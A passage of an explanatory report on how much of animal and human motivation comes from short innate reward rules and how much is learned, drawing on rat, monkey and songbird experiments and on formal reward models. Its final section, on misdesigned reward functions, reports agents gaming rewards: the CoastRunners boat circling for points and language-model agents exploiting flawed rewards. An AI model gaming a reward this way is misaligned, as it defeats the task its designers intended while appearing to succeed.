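If this is right, three lines of code could account for much of human social life, which would strongly support the short-program view. Byrnes considers the innate detectors and the assessors solid and feels "pretty good" about the trick for reading other people's feelings, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. He has already revised one of them. He used to think people want admiration from those they admire, and now thinks they want it from anyone whose reactions seem to matter a lot to them.

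### What evidence there is for thought assessors

Marblestone cites fruit flies as support. He reports that they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to combinations of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, external events. Each kind signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. He interprets this as an ancient arrangement for training many separate assessors.

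The flies make one part of the theory more plausible, since they show that a brain can have many specialised teaching signals instead of a single reward. But the theory also requires the assessors' predictions to feed back into the reward calculation, and a count of dopamine neurons can't establish that. Twenty is also far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of assessors that Byrnes expects in people.

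The evidence for the social circuit is weaker. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and others in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they were on friendly terms with it. He concedes that a much simpler rule could explain both results. For example, contented rats might make a certain squeak that other rats find rewarding.

Nobody has found the proposed neurons either. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says the friend and enemy groups are, to his knowledge, "not yet known to science". He guesses that the conspecific signal comes from the front of the hypothalamus, near the parenting and company circuits that Dulac's laboratory studied. To look for it, he suggests finding an innate face detector, listing the cells it connects to and testing them one by one. Marblestone thinks that testing the wider theory without a better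 map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition".

Byrnes presents the social circuit in diagrams and reports no simulation of it. Other researchers have simulated some of the ideas it relies on.

### Learning about hands from one motion cue

In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published a model of how babies might learn to recognise hands, which are hard to learn from pictures because they are small and constantly change shape. The model begins with one innate cue, a "mover" event, in which a moving patch of the image touches something stationary, which then moves or changes, as when a hand picks up a cup. Harari (2012) gives the details in *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition*.

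The model was given unlabelled videos of people doing everyday things. It treated each mover as a probable hand, tracked it, and used the images to train a detector that recognises hands by their appearance. It then trained a second detector that finds hands from the position of the rest of the body. Each detector supplied new training examples for the other. If the first recognised a hand in a familiar pose, the second could learn the body position that went with it, and later find hands in poses that were new to the first. Accuracy rose quickly over the first few rounds and approached that of a system trained on the same videos with human labels.

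Harari also tested whether a simpler starting point would be enough. Standard methods that pick out eye-catching or informative parts of an image did not learn about hands by themselves, even with a lot of training data. To test whether babies might learn about hands by watching their own, Harari trained a detector on views of a person's own hands. It did worse than the detector trained on movers and failed to recognise other people's hands handling objects.

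The model can then use the same cue to learn something more abstract, the direction of a person's gaze. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so when a mover event begins, the direction from the person's face to the point of contact is probably the direction of their gaze. The model saved an image of the face at that moment and learned to associate it with that direction. Slides from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describe a test on 700 images of eight people, in which the person being tested was never in the model's training set. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* reports that the model's accuracy approached that of adults under similar conditions.

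This is good evidence that a one-sentence rule can connect to a complex concept without specifying where the brain will store it. A reader would also have trouble guessing the result from the rule, which doesn't mention hands or eyes. A billiard ball that hits another would also count as a mover. The model learned about hands because its videos showed people handling things, and it would presumably have learned about balls from videos of billiards.

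Besides that one cue, however, the model had a ready-made face detector built in, and it needed machinery for detecting motion and comparing images. The researchers justify the face detector with evidence that babies can find faces before they can follow gazes. The model also learned only to perceive things. To get from gaze to desire, the brain would still need a rule that attaches a reward to, for example, someone looking at you.

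### Reward as a return to balance

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin wrote down an explicit formula for reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the idea that an animal has an ideal level, or setpoint, for each of several bodily variables, such as blood sugar and temperature. They define the animal's drive as its distance from all the setpoints together:

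D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first variable, h₁* is its setpoint, and H stands for all the current levels. The exponents n and m determine how much more a large deviation matters than a small one. If an outcome such as a meal changes the levels by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Take an animal with only two variables, energy and water, and set n to 4 and m to 2. If it is 3 units short of energy and 1 unit short of water, its drive is √(3⁴ + 1⁴) = √82, or about 9.06. One unit of food cuts the energy shortfall to 2 and the drive to √17, or 4.12, so the food is worth 4.93. The reward changes with the animal's condition:

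| Energy shortfall | Water shortfall | What the animal takes | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 unit of food | 9.06 | 4.12 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 unit of food | 4.12 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 unit of food | 12.73 | 9.85 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 unit of water | 9.06 | 9.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 units of food | 1.00 | 4.00 | −3.00 |

Food is worth more to a hungrier animal and less to a very thirsty one, and too much food is a punishment. Keramati and Gutkin show that the first two effects, and a preference for safe options over risky ones with the same average payoff, follow whenever n > m > 1. Separate rules for hunger, thirst and their interactions would take many more lines of code, so here a general principle replaces some of Byrnes's "business logic".

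They also prove that an animal that maximises its total reward will keep its body as close to the setpoints as possible, provided it values early rewards more than late ones. To see why the condition matters, add up the rewards over a whole journey without discounting the later ones. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving

total reward = D(H at the start) − D(H at the end)

Without discounting, an animal that nearly starved halfway through would score as well as one that stayed healthy throughout. Discounting later rewards fixes this flaw by giving the animal a reason to correct problems early. An auditor who checked the formula for r but not the discount rate could easily miss the flaw.

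Animals also act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly gave animals a cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop shrank over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, although its reward formula contains nothing about cues or alcohol.

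One input to the formula, K, is harder to read. An animal can't wait for digestion to find out how a meal has affected its body, so Keramati and Gutkin assume the brain estimates K from taste and smell. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water they could drink, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. It may also explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. The estimate could be innate or learned. If it is learned, the reward for a food depends on the animal's past meals as well as on the formula. Later papers have applied the model to salt appetite and long-term eating habits.

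### Byrnes against a single feedback principle

A 14-part series on the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold treats every drive as a feedback system, describing the mind as a collection of "governors" that each correct an error, much like a thermostat. Byrnes replied in 2025 that feedback is real and important but that the brain needn't have a grand unified theory. He points out that the body doesn't have one either, since the shoulder has a ball-and-socket joint and the kidney filters blood.

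He objects mainly that the theory requires made-up errors. Eating a sundae might correct a shortage of sugar, but enjoying a view would have to correct a shortage of beautiful views, and injecting heroin a shortage of heroin. He prefers to describe pleasure as a brain signal that something good is happening, with correcting an imbalance as one important case. He says even the AgRP hunger neurons only loosely fit the model of a setpoint and an error signal.

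Keramati and Gutkin anticipated part of this objection. They argue that when opposing forces hold a bodily variable at some level, mathematicians can always write an equivalent formula with that level as the setpoint. This defends the mathematics but weakens the claim that the reward function is short. If a theorist can add a new variable and setpoint for every pleasure, the formula stays the same while the list of variables grows into the long list of special cases that Byrnes expected. Their account of overeating also adds a separate bonus for very tasty food, which applies even when the animal needs nothing.

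### Letting evolution choose the reward

Researchers can let a program search for a reward function instead of designing one themselves. David Ackley and Michael Littman did this in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their simulated creatures lived among plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the creature's current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned from experience, using rises in the rating as its reward. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longer than those that could do only one.

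Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto put the idea more formally in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). In their account, the best reward function is

r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(history of an agent that learns from r)

where F is fitness, the thing evolution selects for. They tried out many reward functions on simulated agents in small grid worlds. In one world, fitness depended only on how much food an agent ate, and the food was inside boxes. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, even though an open box contributed nothing to fitness by itself. The reward encouraged the agents to practise a skill that later got them fed.

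These experiments show that evolution can find useful rewards that differ from its own criterion, which supports the idea that a reward function consists of many intermediate goals. They also show how easily someone could misread such a function, since a reader who found a reward for opening boxes in the code could not tell from that line that it was there because of food. But the experimenters gave the agents ready-made inputs such as "plant nearby" and "box open", so the experiments don't address the symbol grounding problem of how a reward can be linked to a concept inside a learned model of the world.

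### Can the genome reach learned concepts?

Alex Turner drew a different lesson from the same problem in his 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. He argued that the genome probably can't specify a circuit that detects a learned concept directly, because the concept's location depends on what the brain learns. Engineers have similar difficulty finding a particular concept in a trained neural network. His argument fits the shard theory he developed with Pope, in which a respected colleague's opinion matters to someone because years of experience have connected approval with smiles, comfort and other things that the innate circuitry can detect.

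Byrnes accepts the premise that the genome can't point to the neurons for "colleague", which is why his model needs thought assessors to find them indirectly. The two men disagree about whether learned concepts affect only a person's values or also the reward itself.

Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that the reward itself has to respond to learned concepts. Suppose an innate detector penalises the sight of a large spider, and generalisation happens only in the learned values. Someone who sees a spider on the wall can then stop the penalty by closing their eyes. At first they still feel uneasy, because a hidden spider resembles a visible one. But hidden spiders repeatedly bring no penalty, so the person eventually learns that closing their eyes solves the problem. The fear lasts if the prediction "there is a spider nearby" can itself trigger the penalty.

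The argument is persuasive for situations that people meet often enough to unlearn a learned value. It is weaker when the value keeps people away from the experience that would change it. In Byrnes's own example, people refuse to try an addictive drug, and their dislike of trying it survives partly because they never get the reward. Turner's view could explain some lasting values in the same way, without any feedback from assessors into the reward.

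The hand-detection model suggests that "inaccessible" is too strong for concepts that come with a reliable crude cue, such as movement, eye contact or a tone of voice. A concept without any such cue may well be inaccessible to the genome, and it is unclear how many human concerns lack one. In a related dispute among psychologists about social norms, Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* rejects the leading theory that people inherit specialised mental machinery for dealing with rules, and proposes a cultural explanation instead. If she is right, the innate program could be shorter than Byrnes thinks, with more left to culture.

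### Reading a rule that depends on a predictor

Suppose Byrnes is roughly right. The reward function then has the form

reward = f(s, p(z))

where s is what the innate senses detect, z is the current thought, p is the set of learned predictors, and f is the innate rule. The genome has to specify f and a way of training p, and both could be short. But the reward for any particular thought depends on what p has learned, and p may have a huge number of connections. Two people with identical copies of f can receive opposite rewards in the same situation. If f subtracts reward whenever p predicts a flinch, a picture of a tarantula presumably costs someone with a phobia a great deal and a spider expert nothing.

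The compassion/spite circuit has the same weakness in a more serious form. Its three lines of code refer to "a person", but the predictors determine who counts as one, so nobody could find the predictors' errors by reading the code. Byrnes thinks they err in both directions, leading people to feel sorry for teddy bears and to be indifferent to the suffering of slaves.

People can also influence their own predictors. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and a person can stop the unpleasantness by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or coming to see the friend as an enemy. Describing the rule as "reward for relieving a friend's suffering" would therefore repeat the mistake of the auditor who approves a penalty for lying when the code penalises getting caught.

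The balance between sympathy and the wish for admiration could depend on experience. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts when she glimpses someone across a room but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit fires mainly when other people are thinking about her, so she grows up caring more about their admiration than their welfare. Someone whose circuit often fires at a distance would grow up with the opposite priorities. Groups also admire different things, and Byrnes notes that the same drive can make people honest in one group and ruthless in another.

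To predict such a person's rewards, a reader would have to test the predictors on many examples or know a lot about the experiences that trained them. The findings could also go out of date, because the predictors keep learning.

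## Which drives animals and people have to learn

Watching a thirsty adult rat drink doesn't show whether it was born wanting water when dehydrated or learned to want it in its first few weeks, because it has drunk hundreds of times before. Similarly, the mice whose AgRP neurons became less active at the sight of chow had presumably eaten chow since weaning, so even a response on the first trial might have been learned.

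Biologists try to tell whether a drive is inherited or learned with a deprivation experiment. They raise an animal without the experience it might be learning from, then create the need or present the object and watch what it does. If the behaviour appears at full strength on the first occasion, the animal didn't need that experience. If it doesn't appear, the experience matters, though the animal may still have inherited much of the drive.

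### Thirst has to be connected to water

In rats, thirst is partly innate and partly learned. Myers and Hall (2001), in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course*, report that even two-day-old pups swallow more water than usual if they are dehydrated when researchers drip it into their mouths. But rats around the age of weaning don't look for water when they are dehydrated. Hall, Arnold and Myers (2000), in *The Acquisition of an Appetite*, found that preventing early experience of dehydration delayed water-seeking, and that a single pairing of water with dehydration could be enough to establish it.

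Pups normally get this experience when they start eating dry food. Myers and Hall tested which part of it matters and found that it was starting to drink while dehydrated. Neither dehydration alone nor exposure to water alone changed how the rats drank in a later test. Rats that had started to drink while dehydrated drank a larger share of their water early in the test, but not more in total, so they seem to have learned to begin promptly rather than how much they needed.

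Changizi, McGehee and Hall reported much the same about food in 2002. Food-deprived pups did not seek food unless they had already eaten while deprived, according to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022). In an older experiment by Moll, young rats going hungry for the first time ate far too little to make up the deficit, then quickly learned to eat more.

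The feeling of having drunk enough seems to be partly learned. Drinking relieves thirst long before the body has absorbed the water. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, let animals drink without being rehydrated while recording from neurons that promote thirst. Water passing through the mouth still quieted these neurons for tens of minutes, in proportion to the amount drunk. The effect faded after repeated drinking without rehydration, as expected if the animals had been predicting relief that no longer came.

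These results fit the reinforcement learning picture fairly well. The genome could supply a sensor for dehydration, a swallowing reflex, and a rule that makes water in the mouth rewarding when the sensor is active. The rat would then learn that water is worth walking to, so the genome would not need to describe what water looks like. But nobody measured the reward itself in the weaning experiments, so the innate rule is inferred from how fast the pups learn.

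Rats also learn which flavours to like from what happens after they swallow. In the experiments that Burton and Balleine review, researchers deprive rats of something such as nutrients, fluid, sodium or calcium, then pair a taste with the missing substance. They sometimes deliver the substance straight into the stomach or a vein to rule out the effect of its own taste. The rats become keener on the paired taste than rats that received the taste and the substance separately. Because rats can learn this way, their genome can leave out a list of foods, but nobody could tell from the genome alone which flavours a given rat will prefer.

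### The appetite for salt

The clearest evidence for an innate drive comes from a salt experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, which Byrnes describes in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. The rats had never been short of salt. A small stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to hate the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall to get away from it.

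The researchers then injected two chemicals that create a severe craving for salt. When the stick next appeared, without any salt water, the rats ran to it and gnawed it. Salt had always disgusted them in this cage, and they had had no chance to learn that they would now like it. The rats had learned the link between the stick and salt, but the change in salt's value seems to have come from an innate rule.

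Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine appear to show that rats have to learn from experience that sugar water is worth seeking when they are thirsty. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain so that neither delivered anything. The rats did not favour the lever, although sugar water would have relieved their thirst and dry pellets would not. Rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

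Byrnes explains the difference mainly by distance. The stick came just before the salt, but after pressing the lever the rat still had to walk to a dispenser and open it. He suggests that the innate rules can respond to learned predictions of bodily events, such as tasting salt, but that these predictions fade within seconds or after a few intervening steps. Balleine's first study supports this, because rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not open the flap over the food. The flap may have smelled of food, which could also explain the result, but a later experiment that deliberately varied the delay also found that experience mattered more for distant outcomes.

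Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went looking for watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls.

This complicates the deprivation test. A rat with a full stomach won't open the flap for food but will still press the lever for it. Two laboratories that recorded different responses could therefore classify the same drive differently, even in the same animals.

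### A readiness to fear snakes

Rhesus monkeys seem to learn much of their fear of snakes, which many people would call innate. In 1980, Susan Mineka and her colleagues compared ten monkeys reared in the wild with ten reared in a laboratory. According to PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, most of the wild-reared monkeys were considerably afraid of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly.

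The laboratory monkeys quickly learned to fear snakes from other monkeys. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) tested whether they would learn any fear as easily. Cook and Mineka made videos of monkeys reacting with terror to a snake, then replaced the snake with either a toy snake or artificial flowers, so that the frightened monkey's behaviour was identical in both versions.

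They showed one version or the other to 22 laboratory-reared monkeys over 12 sessions. Before and after the sessions, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or some flowers to get a treat. Both groups reached quickly at first. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake videos hesitated much longer and showed more signs of fear, such as clutching the cage, while those that had watched the flower videos still reached straight over the flowers. A second experiment with 20 monkeys gave the same result with a toy crocodile in place of the snake and a toy rabbit in place of the flowers.

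The flowers were brighter than the snakes, so the monkeys probably noticed them. In another study by the same researchers, monkeys learned at fairly similar rates whether flowers or snakes signalled a reward. Of 13 monkeys that had watched others fear flowers and stay calm around snakes, two showed signs of becoming afraid of snakes anyway.

What these monkeys inherited looks less like a fear than like a readiness to acquire one. It can be written as a small change to the learning rule for a thought assessor:

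wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(f − p)xᵢ

Here f is a fright, which another monkey's terror can presumably set off, and each input has its own learning rate αᵢ. The other symbols mean the same as before. With made-up rates of 0.3 for snakes and 0.01 for flowers, one pairing per session and no other inputs, 12 sessions would bring the snake's connection to 0.99 but the flower's to only 0.11.

The bias would then be in the learning rates, so someone who read only the reward function would miss it. The bias also requires a way to recognize snake-like things before the monkey has learned what snakes are. *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates* (Setogawa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) reviews recordings from a visual pathway that runs from the superior colliculus to the amygdala and bypasses the primary visual cortex. Neurons along this pathway respond to images of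 snakes. The detector could plausibly be there, though a monkey could detect a snake without fearing it.

Some researchers still call the fear itself innate. *Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* (2025) describes innate fear of snakes as well documented in many primates. Part of the disagreement is about what "innate" means. *A neuro-behavioural model of neophobia* (2026) cites, as an example of innate fears, that people "readily learn to fear snakes". It also describes broad early fears becoming more specific as an animal learns what is harmless.

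In *From words to worries*, Reider, Landry Yuan and colleagues (2026) watched 62 parent-child pairs, half in the United States and half in Hong Kong, read a picture book about snakes, spiders, lizards and turtles. The Hong Kong parents were more afraid of snakes and spoke about them more negatively, but their children reported less fear of snakes than the American children. This counts against the idea that children absorb their parents' fear in proportion to what they hear, but the evidence isn't strong. The samples were small, and the team recruited some of the Hong Kong families through an eco-tourism company, whose customers' children may be unusually comfortable with animals.

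### Harlow's cloth and wire mothers

In the 1950s, most psychologists thought a baby loved its mother because she fed it. They considered hunger, thirst and pain basic drives, and affection what this report calls a learned value. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, noticed that bottle-fed infant monkeys became attached to the cloth pads on their cage floors and threw tantrums when staff took the pads away to clean them.

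In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) tested the feeding theory. He gave each of eight newborn macaques two artificial mothers, one made from a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other from wire mesh. Both were warm. The cloth mother fed four of the infants and the wire mother fed the other four. If attachment came from feeding, each infant should have grown attached to the mother that fed it.

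All the infants preferred the cloth figure, and the preference lasted through 165 days of testing. As they got older, those that fed from the wire figure became less interested in it and more interested in the cloth one, the opposite of what the feeding theory predicts. When Harlow put a moving toy bear in the cage, the infants ran to the cloth figure regardless of which one fed them. In a strange room, they showed half as many signs of distress when the cloth figure was there.

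Harlow also argued that the bond lasted too long to have been learned from food. A liking learned from food tends to fade once the food stops, like the rat's estimate of the corner without sugar. He separated the first four infants from their artificial mothers at about five and a half months, and in tests over the next six months they still rushed to the cloth figure and clung to it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each visit gave them soft contact again, which could have refreshed the bond.

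Harlow's control animals suggest that the innate part of attachment may be a reward for soft contact, and that the infant learns from this reward which object is its mother. This is a narrower claim than the usual lesson that attachment itself is innate. In the strange room, the cloth figure did not soothe four infants raised without any artificial mother. In another test, infants raised without one were no keener to look at the cloth figure than at the wire one.

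A rule like that is short, but a reader could easily misjudge it. In the wild, "stay close to your mother" would be a fair summary, because the soft, warm thing an infant clings to is nearly always its mother. Elsewhere, the same rule can lead an infant to cling to something else. Nielsen (2026), in *A viral monkey, his plushie, and a 70-year-old experiment*, draws the comparison with Punch, a young macaque in a Japanese zoo who was abandoned at birth and took comfort in a toy orangutan from his keepers.

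Mothers may follow a similar rule. Harvard Medical School's *Mother's Love* describes eight occasions on which the neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone saw macaque mothers bond with stuffed toys just after giving birth. She suggests that they recognise an infant mainly by its softness. She observed only five mothers over ten years, and had not set out to study bonding. In *Triggers for better science* (2022), 260 researchers on animal behaviour and welfare objected to the work on ethical grounds and criticised its standards.

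### Birdsong as a mixed case

A songbird has an innate urge to match a tutor's song, but it has to learn that song. A young zebra finch that grows up without hearing an adult still sings, but its song is abnormal.

*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), by Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues at Cornell, reports how finches' dopamine neurons respond to the birds' own singing. While adult finches sang, the researchers sometimes played a sound that made a chosen syllable seem wrong. The neurons fired less just after a distorted syllable, and more when the syllable could have been distorted but wasn't. The birds received no food or water for singing well.

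The error is again r − V, but r is now the quality of the syllable instead of sugar. Suppose a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one scores 0. If the researchers distort a syllable half the time, the bird's estimate V settles around 0.5, so a clean version gives an error of +0.5 and a distorted one gives −0.5. If they never distort a syllable, its V is 1, and singing it cleanly gives no error. In line with this, the size of the dopamine response depended on how often the researchers distorted the syllable.

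Artificial noise is an unusual kind of error, so it matters that *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar signal in young finches learning naturally. Dopamine rose after attempts that were closer than recent ones to the song the bird would eventually sing, and fell after attempts that were further away. The dopamine signal also predicted how the song would change.

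Marblestone suggests in Asterisk that the bird first learns to judge how well a sound matches the memorised song, and then uses that judgement to train its singing. If so, the part of the brain that provides the reward is itself trained.

Finches copy some songs more accurately than others, though. In a 2009 study, Olga Fehér and colleagues started a colony with an isolated bird whose song was abnormal. Young birds learned the song from it, and later generations learned from them. Each generation changed the song slightly, and within three or four generations it resembled the song of wild finches. The genome evidently encodes some preferences about melody, but they were too weak to show clearly in a single bird.

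### What people might be born wanting

Researchers can't raise a child without language or company to see which motives appear, so claims about people rest on studies of animals and babies, brain imaging, and comparisons between cultures. Researchers understandably disagree about how much of human motivation is innate.

In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) and later work, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that all mammals share seven basic emotional systems, which he called seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic (the distress of separation) and play. His main evidence was that electrically stimulating particular places below the cortex produces organised emotional behaviour, and that animals will work to turn the stimulation on or off. He also found that young rats without a cortex still play. The list is short, but each system could contain a lot of detail, so the reward function may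 still be long.

Play shows how learning might make one of Panksepp's systems more complicated. Marblestone's essay summarises Byrnes's idea that mild signs of danger innately trigger laughter in an animal that is otherwise safe. Tickling or peekaboo would be enough to make a baby laugh. As the child grows up, thought assessors would learn to predict the same reaction from social awkwardness or a surprising remark, so the adult would laugh at jokes that the genome doesn't specify.

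The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that emotions such as anger or fear have innate circuits of their own. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that people are born with a sense of whether their body feels good or bad and how worked up it is. The brain then uses concepts learned from other people to turn those feelings into, say, anger or embarrassment. She points out that the expressions and bodily changes that go with anger vary greatly from one occasion to the next.

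Barrett and Panksepp disagree less about animals than it first appears. Barrett accepts that there are innate circuits for freezing and fleeing, but doesn't think a circuit for freezing is a circuit for fear. The length of the reward code depends more on the circuits than on their names, because an engineer copying a rat's defences would have to write the freezing rule whatever the circuit was called.

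In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit only a few traits that set them apart from other apes. She lists a friendlier temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general-purpose learning. She thinks children acquire much else that seems distinctively human, including imitation and the ability to read minds, from the people around them. People would also inherit hunger, pain and the rest of what they share with other mammals.

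Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield go furthest towards learned ends. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), they point out that in a laboratory an experimenter decides what counts as a reward, while in ordinary life nobody does. They propose that people compare where they are with where they want to be, and treat getting closer as the reward. This resembles Keramati and Gutkin's formula, except that a person can choose the setpoint. For a single goal g and current position x, it comes to

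r = |g − x before| − |g − x after|

Someone who wants to run 10 kilometres and improves from 6 to 7 gets a reward of 1. If they decide that 5 kilometres is enough, the same change gives −1. The code is the same in both cases and contains nothing about running.

There is some evidence that the brain can work this way. In *Executive function assigns value to novel goal-congruent outcomes* (2022), Samuel McDougle and colleagues asked people to learn from unfamiliar images that stood for success. They did, and the images produced reward-like signals in brain areas associated with dopamine. But the participants were following instructions and may have wanted to please the researchers or finish well, which could reflect an older drive. The theory also has to explain why people set the goals they do. If innate drives influence that choice, some of the code that seemed unnecessary is still needed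 for choosing goals.

### Why there is no learned percentage

The experiments above show why a claim such as "80% of human motivation is learned" wouldn't mean much.

| Drive | Apparently present without the experience | What experience adds |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Sensing dehydration, swallowing | Seeking water, feeling relief before absorption |
| Salt appetite | Wanting salt when short of it | Which cues signal salt |
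| Fear of snakes | Readiness to learn the fear | The fear itself |
| Infant attachment | Liking for soft contact | Which object to cling to |
| Birdsong | The urge to copy, weak preferences about melody | The song to copy |

Four of these five drives (80%) are learned if a drive counts as learned whenever the full behaviour doesn't appear without experience, but none are if a learned drive can have no innate parts. Counting the parts of each drive separately doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on how finely the parts are divided. The row for thirst has two innate parts and two learned ones, but splitting swallowing into its dozens of muscle commands would make thirst almost entirely innate.

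The share of whole drives that are innate also depends on how we group them. Suppose a rat has innate appetites for water, salt, calories and warmth, and has learned to like 200 flavours. If we count each liking as a separate drive, 4 out of 204 are innate, or about 2%. If we count all the flavours under calories, there are four drives and all of them are innate. Panksepp's list is shorter than a list of every hypothalamic circuit would be, partly because he grouped items together.

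There is also no good way to divide a single drive into inherited and learned shares. Cook and Mineka's monkeys needed both the inherited bias and the video to become afraid. Without the video they reached over the snake, and when the video showed flowers in place of the snake, they didn't learn to fear the flowers. Removing either the bias or the video removes nearly all of the fear, so if each were credited with the fear lost in its absence, the shares would add up to almost 200%.

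### Shorter code that predicts less

An animal's genome doesn't have to specify the drives that the animal can learn, so more learning makes the innate code shorter. It also leaves more of the animal's eventual wants undetermined. It is therefore better to ask how much someone could predict about those wants from the innate code alone than whether the code is short.

Description length, written K as before, makes this exact. Let G be the innate code and W a full description of what one adult wants, and let K(W | G) be the description length of W for someone who already has G. Then

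K(W | G) ≥ K(W) − K(G) − c

where c is a small constant. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an adult's wants take 10 megabytes to describe and the innate code takes 120 kilobytes, the size of 3,000 lines. Someone who knows the code perfectly still lacks at least 9.88 megabytes, which has to come from the person's experience or from chance events in development. If half the innate rules turned out to be learned, the code would shrink to 60 kilobytes and the minimum gap would grow to 9.94.

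The formula treats all wants as equally important, which they aren't. A few lines about pain, hunger and suffocation would predict much of what nearly everyone avoids, while most of the missing megabytes might concern songs, hobbies and favourite dishes. But the missing part could also include whom a person loves and which groups they consider enemies.

Kennedy told Middlebrooks that animals tend to converge on the same drives, so in practice people can predict more than they could from the code alone. Almost every rat learns to look for water when dehydrated, because almost every rat goes from milk to dry food and finds water nearby. Harlow's infant macaques presumably had the same innate rules as wild macaques, but they became attached to a block of wood.

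## How well people can read reward code they wrote themselves

Researchers have checked many of the short reward functions that engineers write and found that serious mistakes are common. Engineers make these mistakes even though the functions are only a few lines long and they know what they meant each line to do. This suggests that being short does not make a reward function easy to read.

### A crash worth 501 points

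CARLA is a simulator for research on self-driving cars. Its designers trained a simulated car with a five-term reward, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out in an appendix. As code, it would look like this:

```
reward = 1.0     * metres_of_progress
       + 0.05    * change_in_speed
       - 0.00002 * change_in_damage
       - 2       * change_in_pavement_overlap
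       - 2       * change_in_wrong_lane_overlap
```

Speed is in kilometres per hour. Damage runs from 0 to 1, and overlap is the share of the car that is on the pavement or in the wrong lane. Every term has a sensible sign. Knox and colleagues then worked out the total for three trips on a one-kilometre route, assuming that a moving car gets up to 60 km/h:

| Trip | Progress | Speed | Damage | Wrong lane | Total |
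|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crashing subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Arriving still scores higher than crashing, because a collision ends the trip and the car gets no points for the rest of the route. But nearly everyone would rather a car stayed parked than set out if it were certain to crash halfway, and the car that crashes scores 501 points more.

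The formula has other oddities. It scores changes in overlap, so a car loses 2 points when it mounts the pavement and regains them when it returns to the road. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the car could drive along the pavement for most of the route with no net penalty. The car also earns 3 more points for reaching the destination at 60 km/h than for stopping there. All of this follows from five lines of arithmetic, but a reader who sees a minus sign in front of "damage" could easily stop checking and miss it.

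Agents do find such gaps. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents still exploit flawed rewards in simple grid worlds.

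### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues wanted to know whether CARLA's reward was unusually bad. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. They applied eight checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 did, and 2 more arguably did |
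| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk of crashing? | All 9 did |
| Can an agent exploit a loophole? | One mild case, no blatant ones |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
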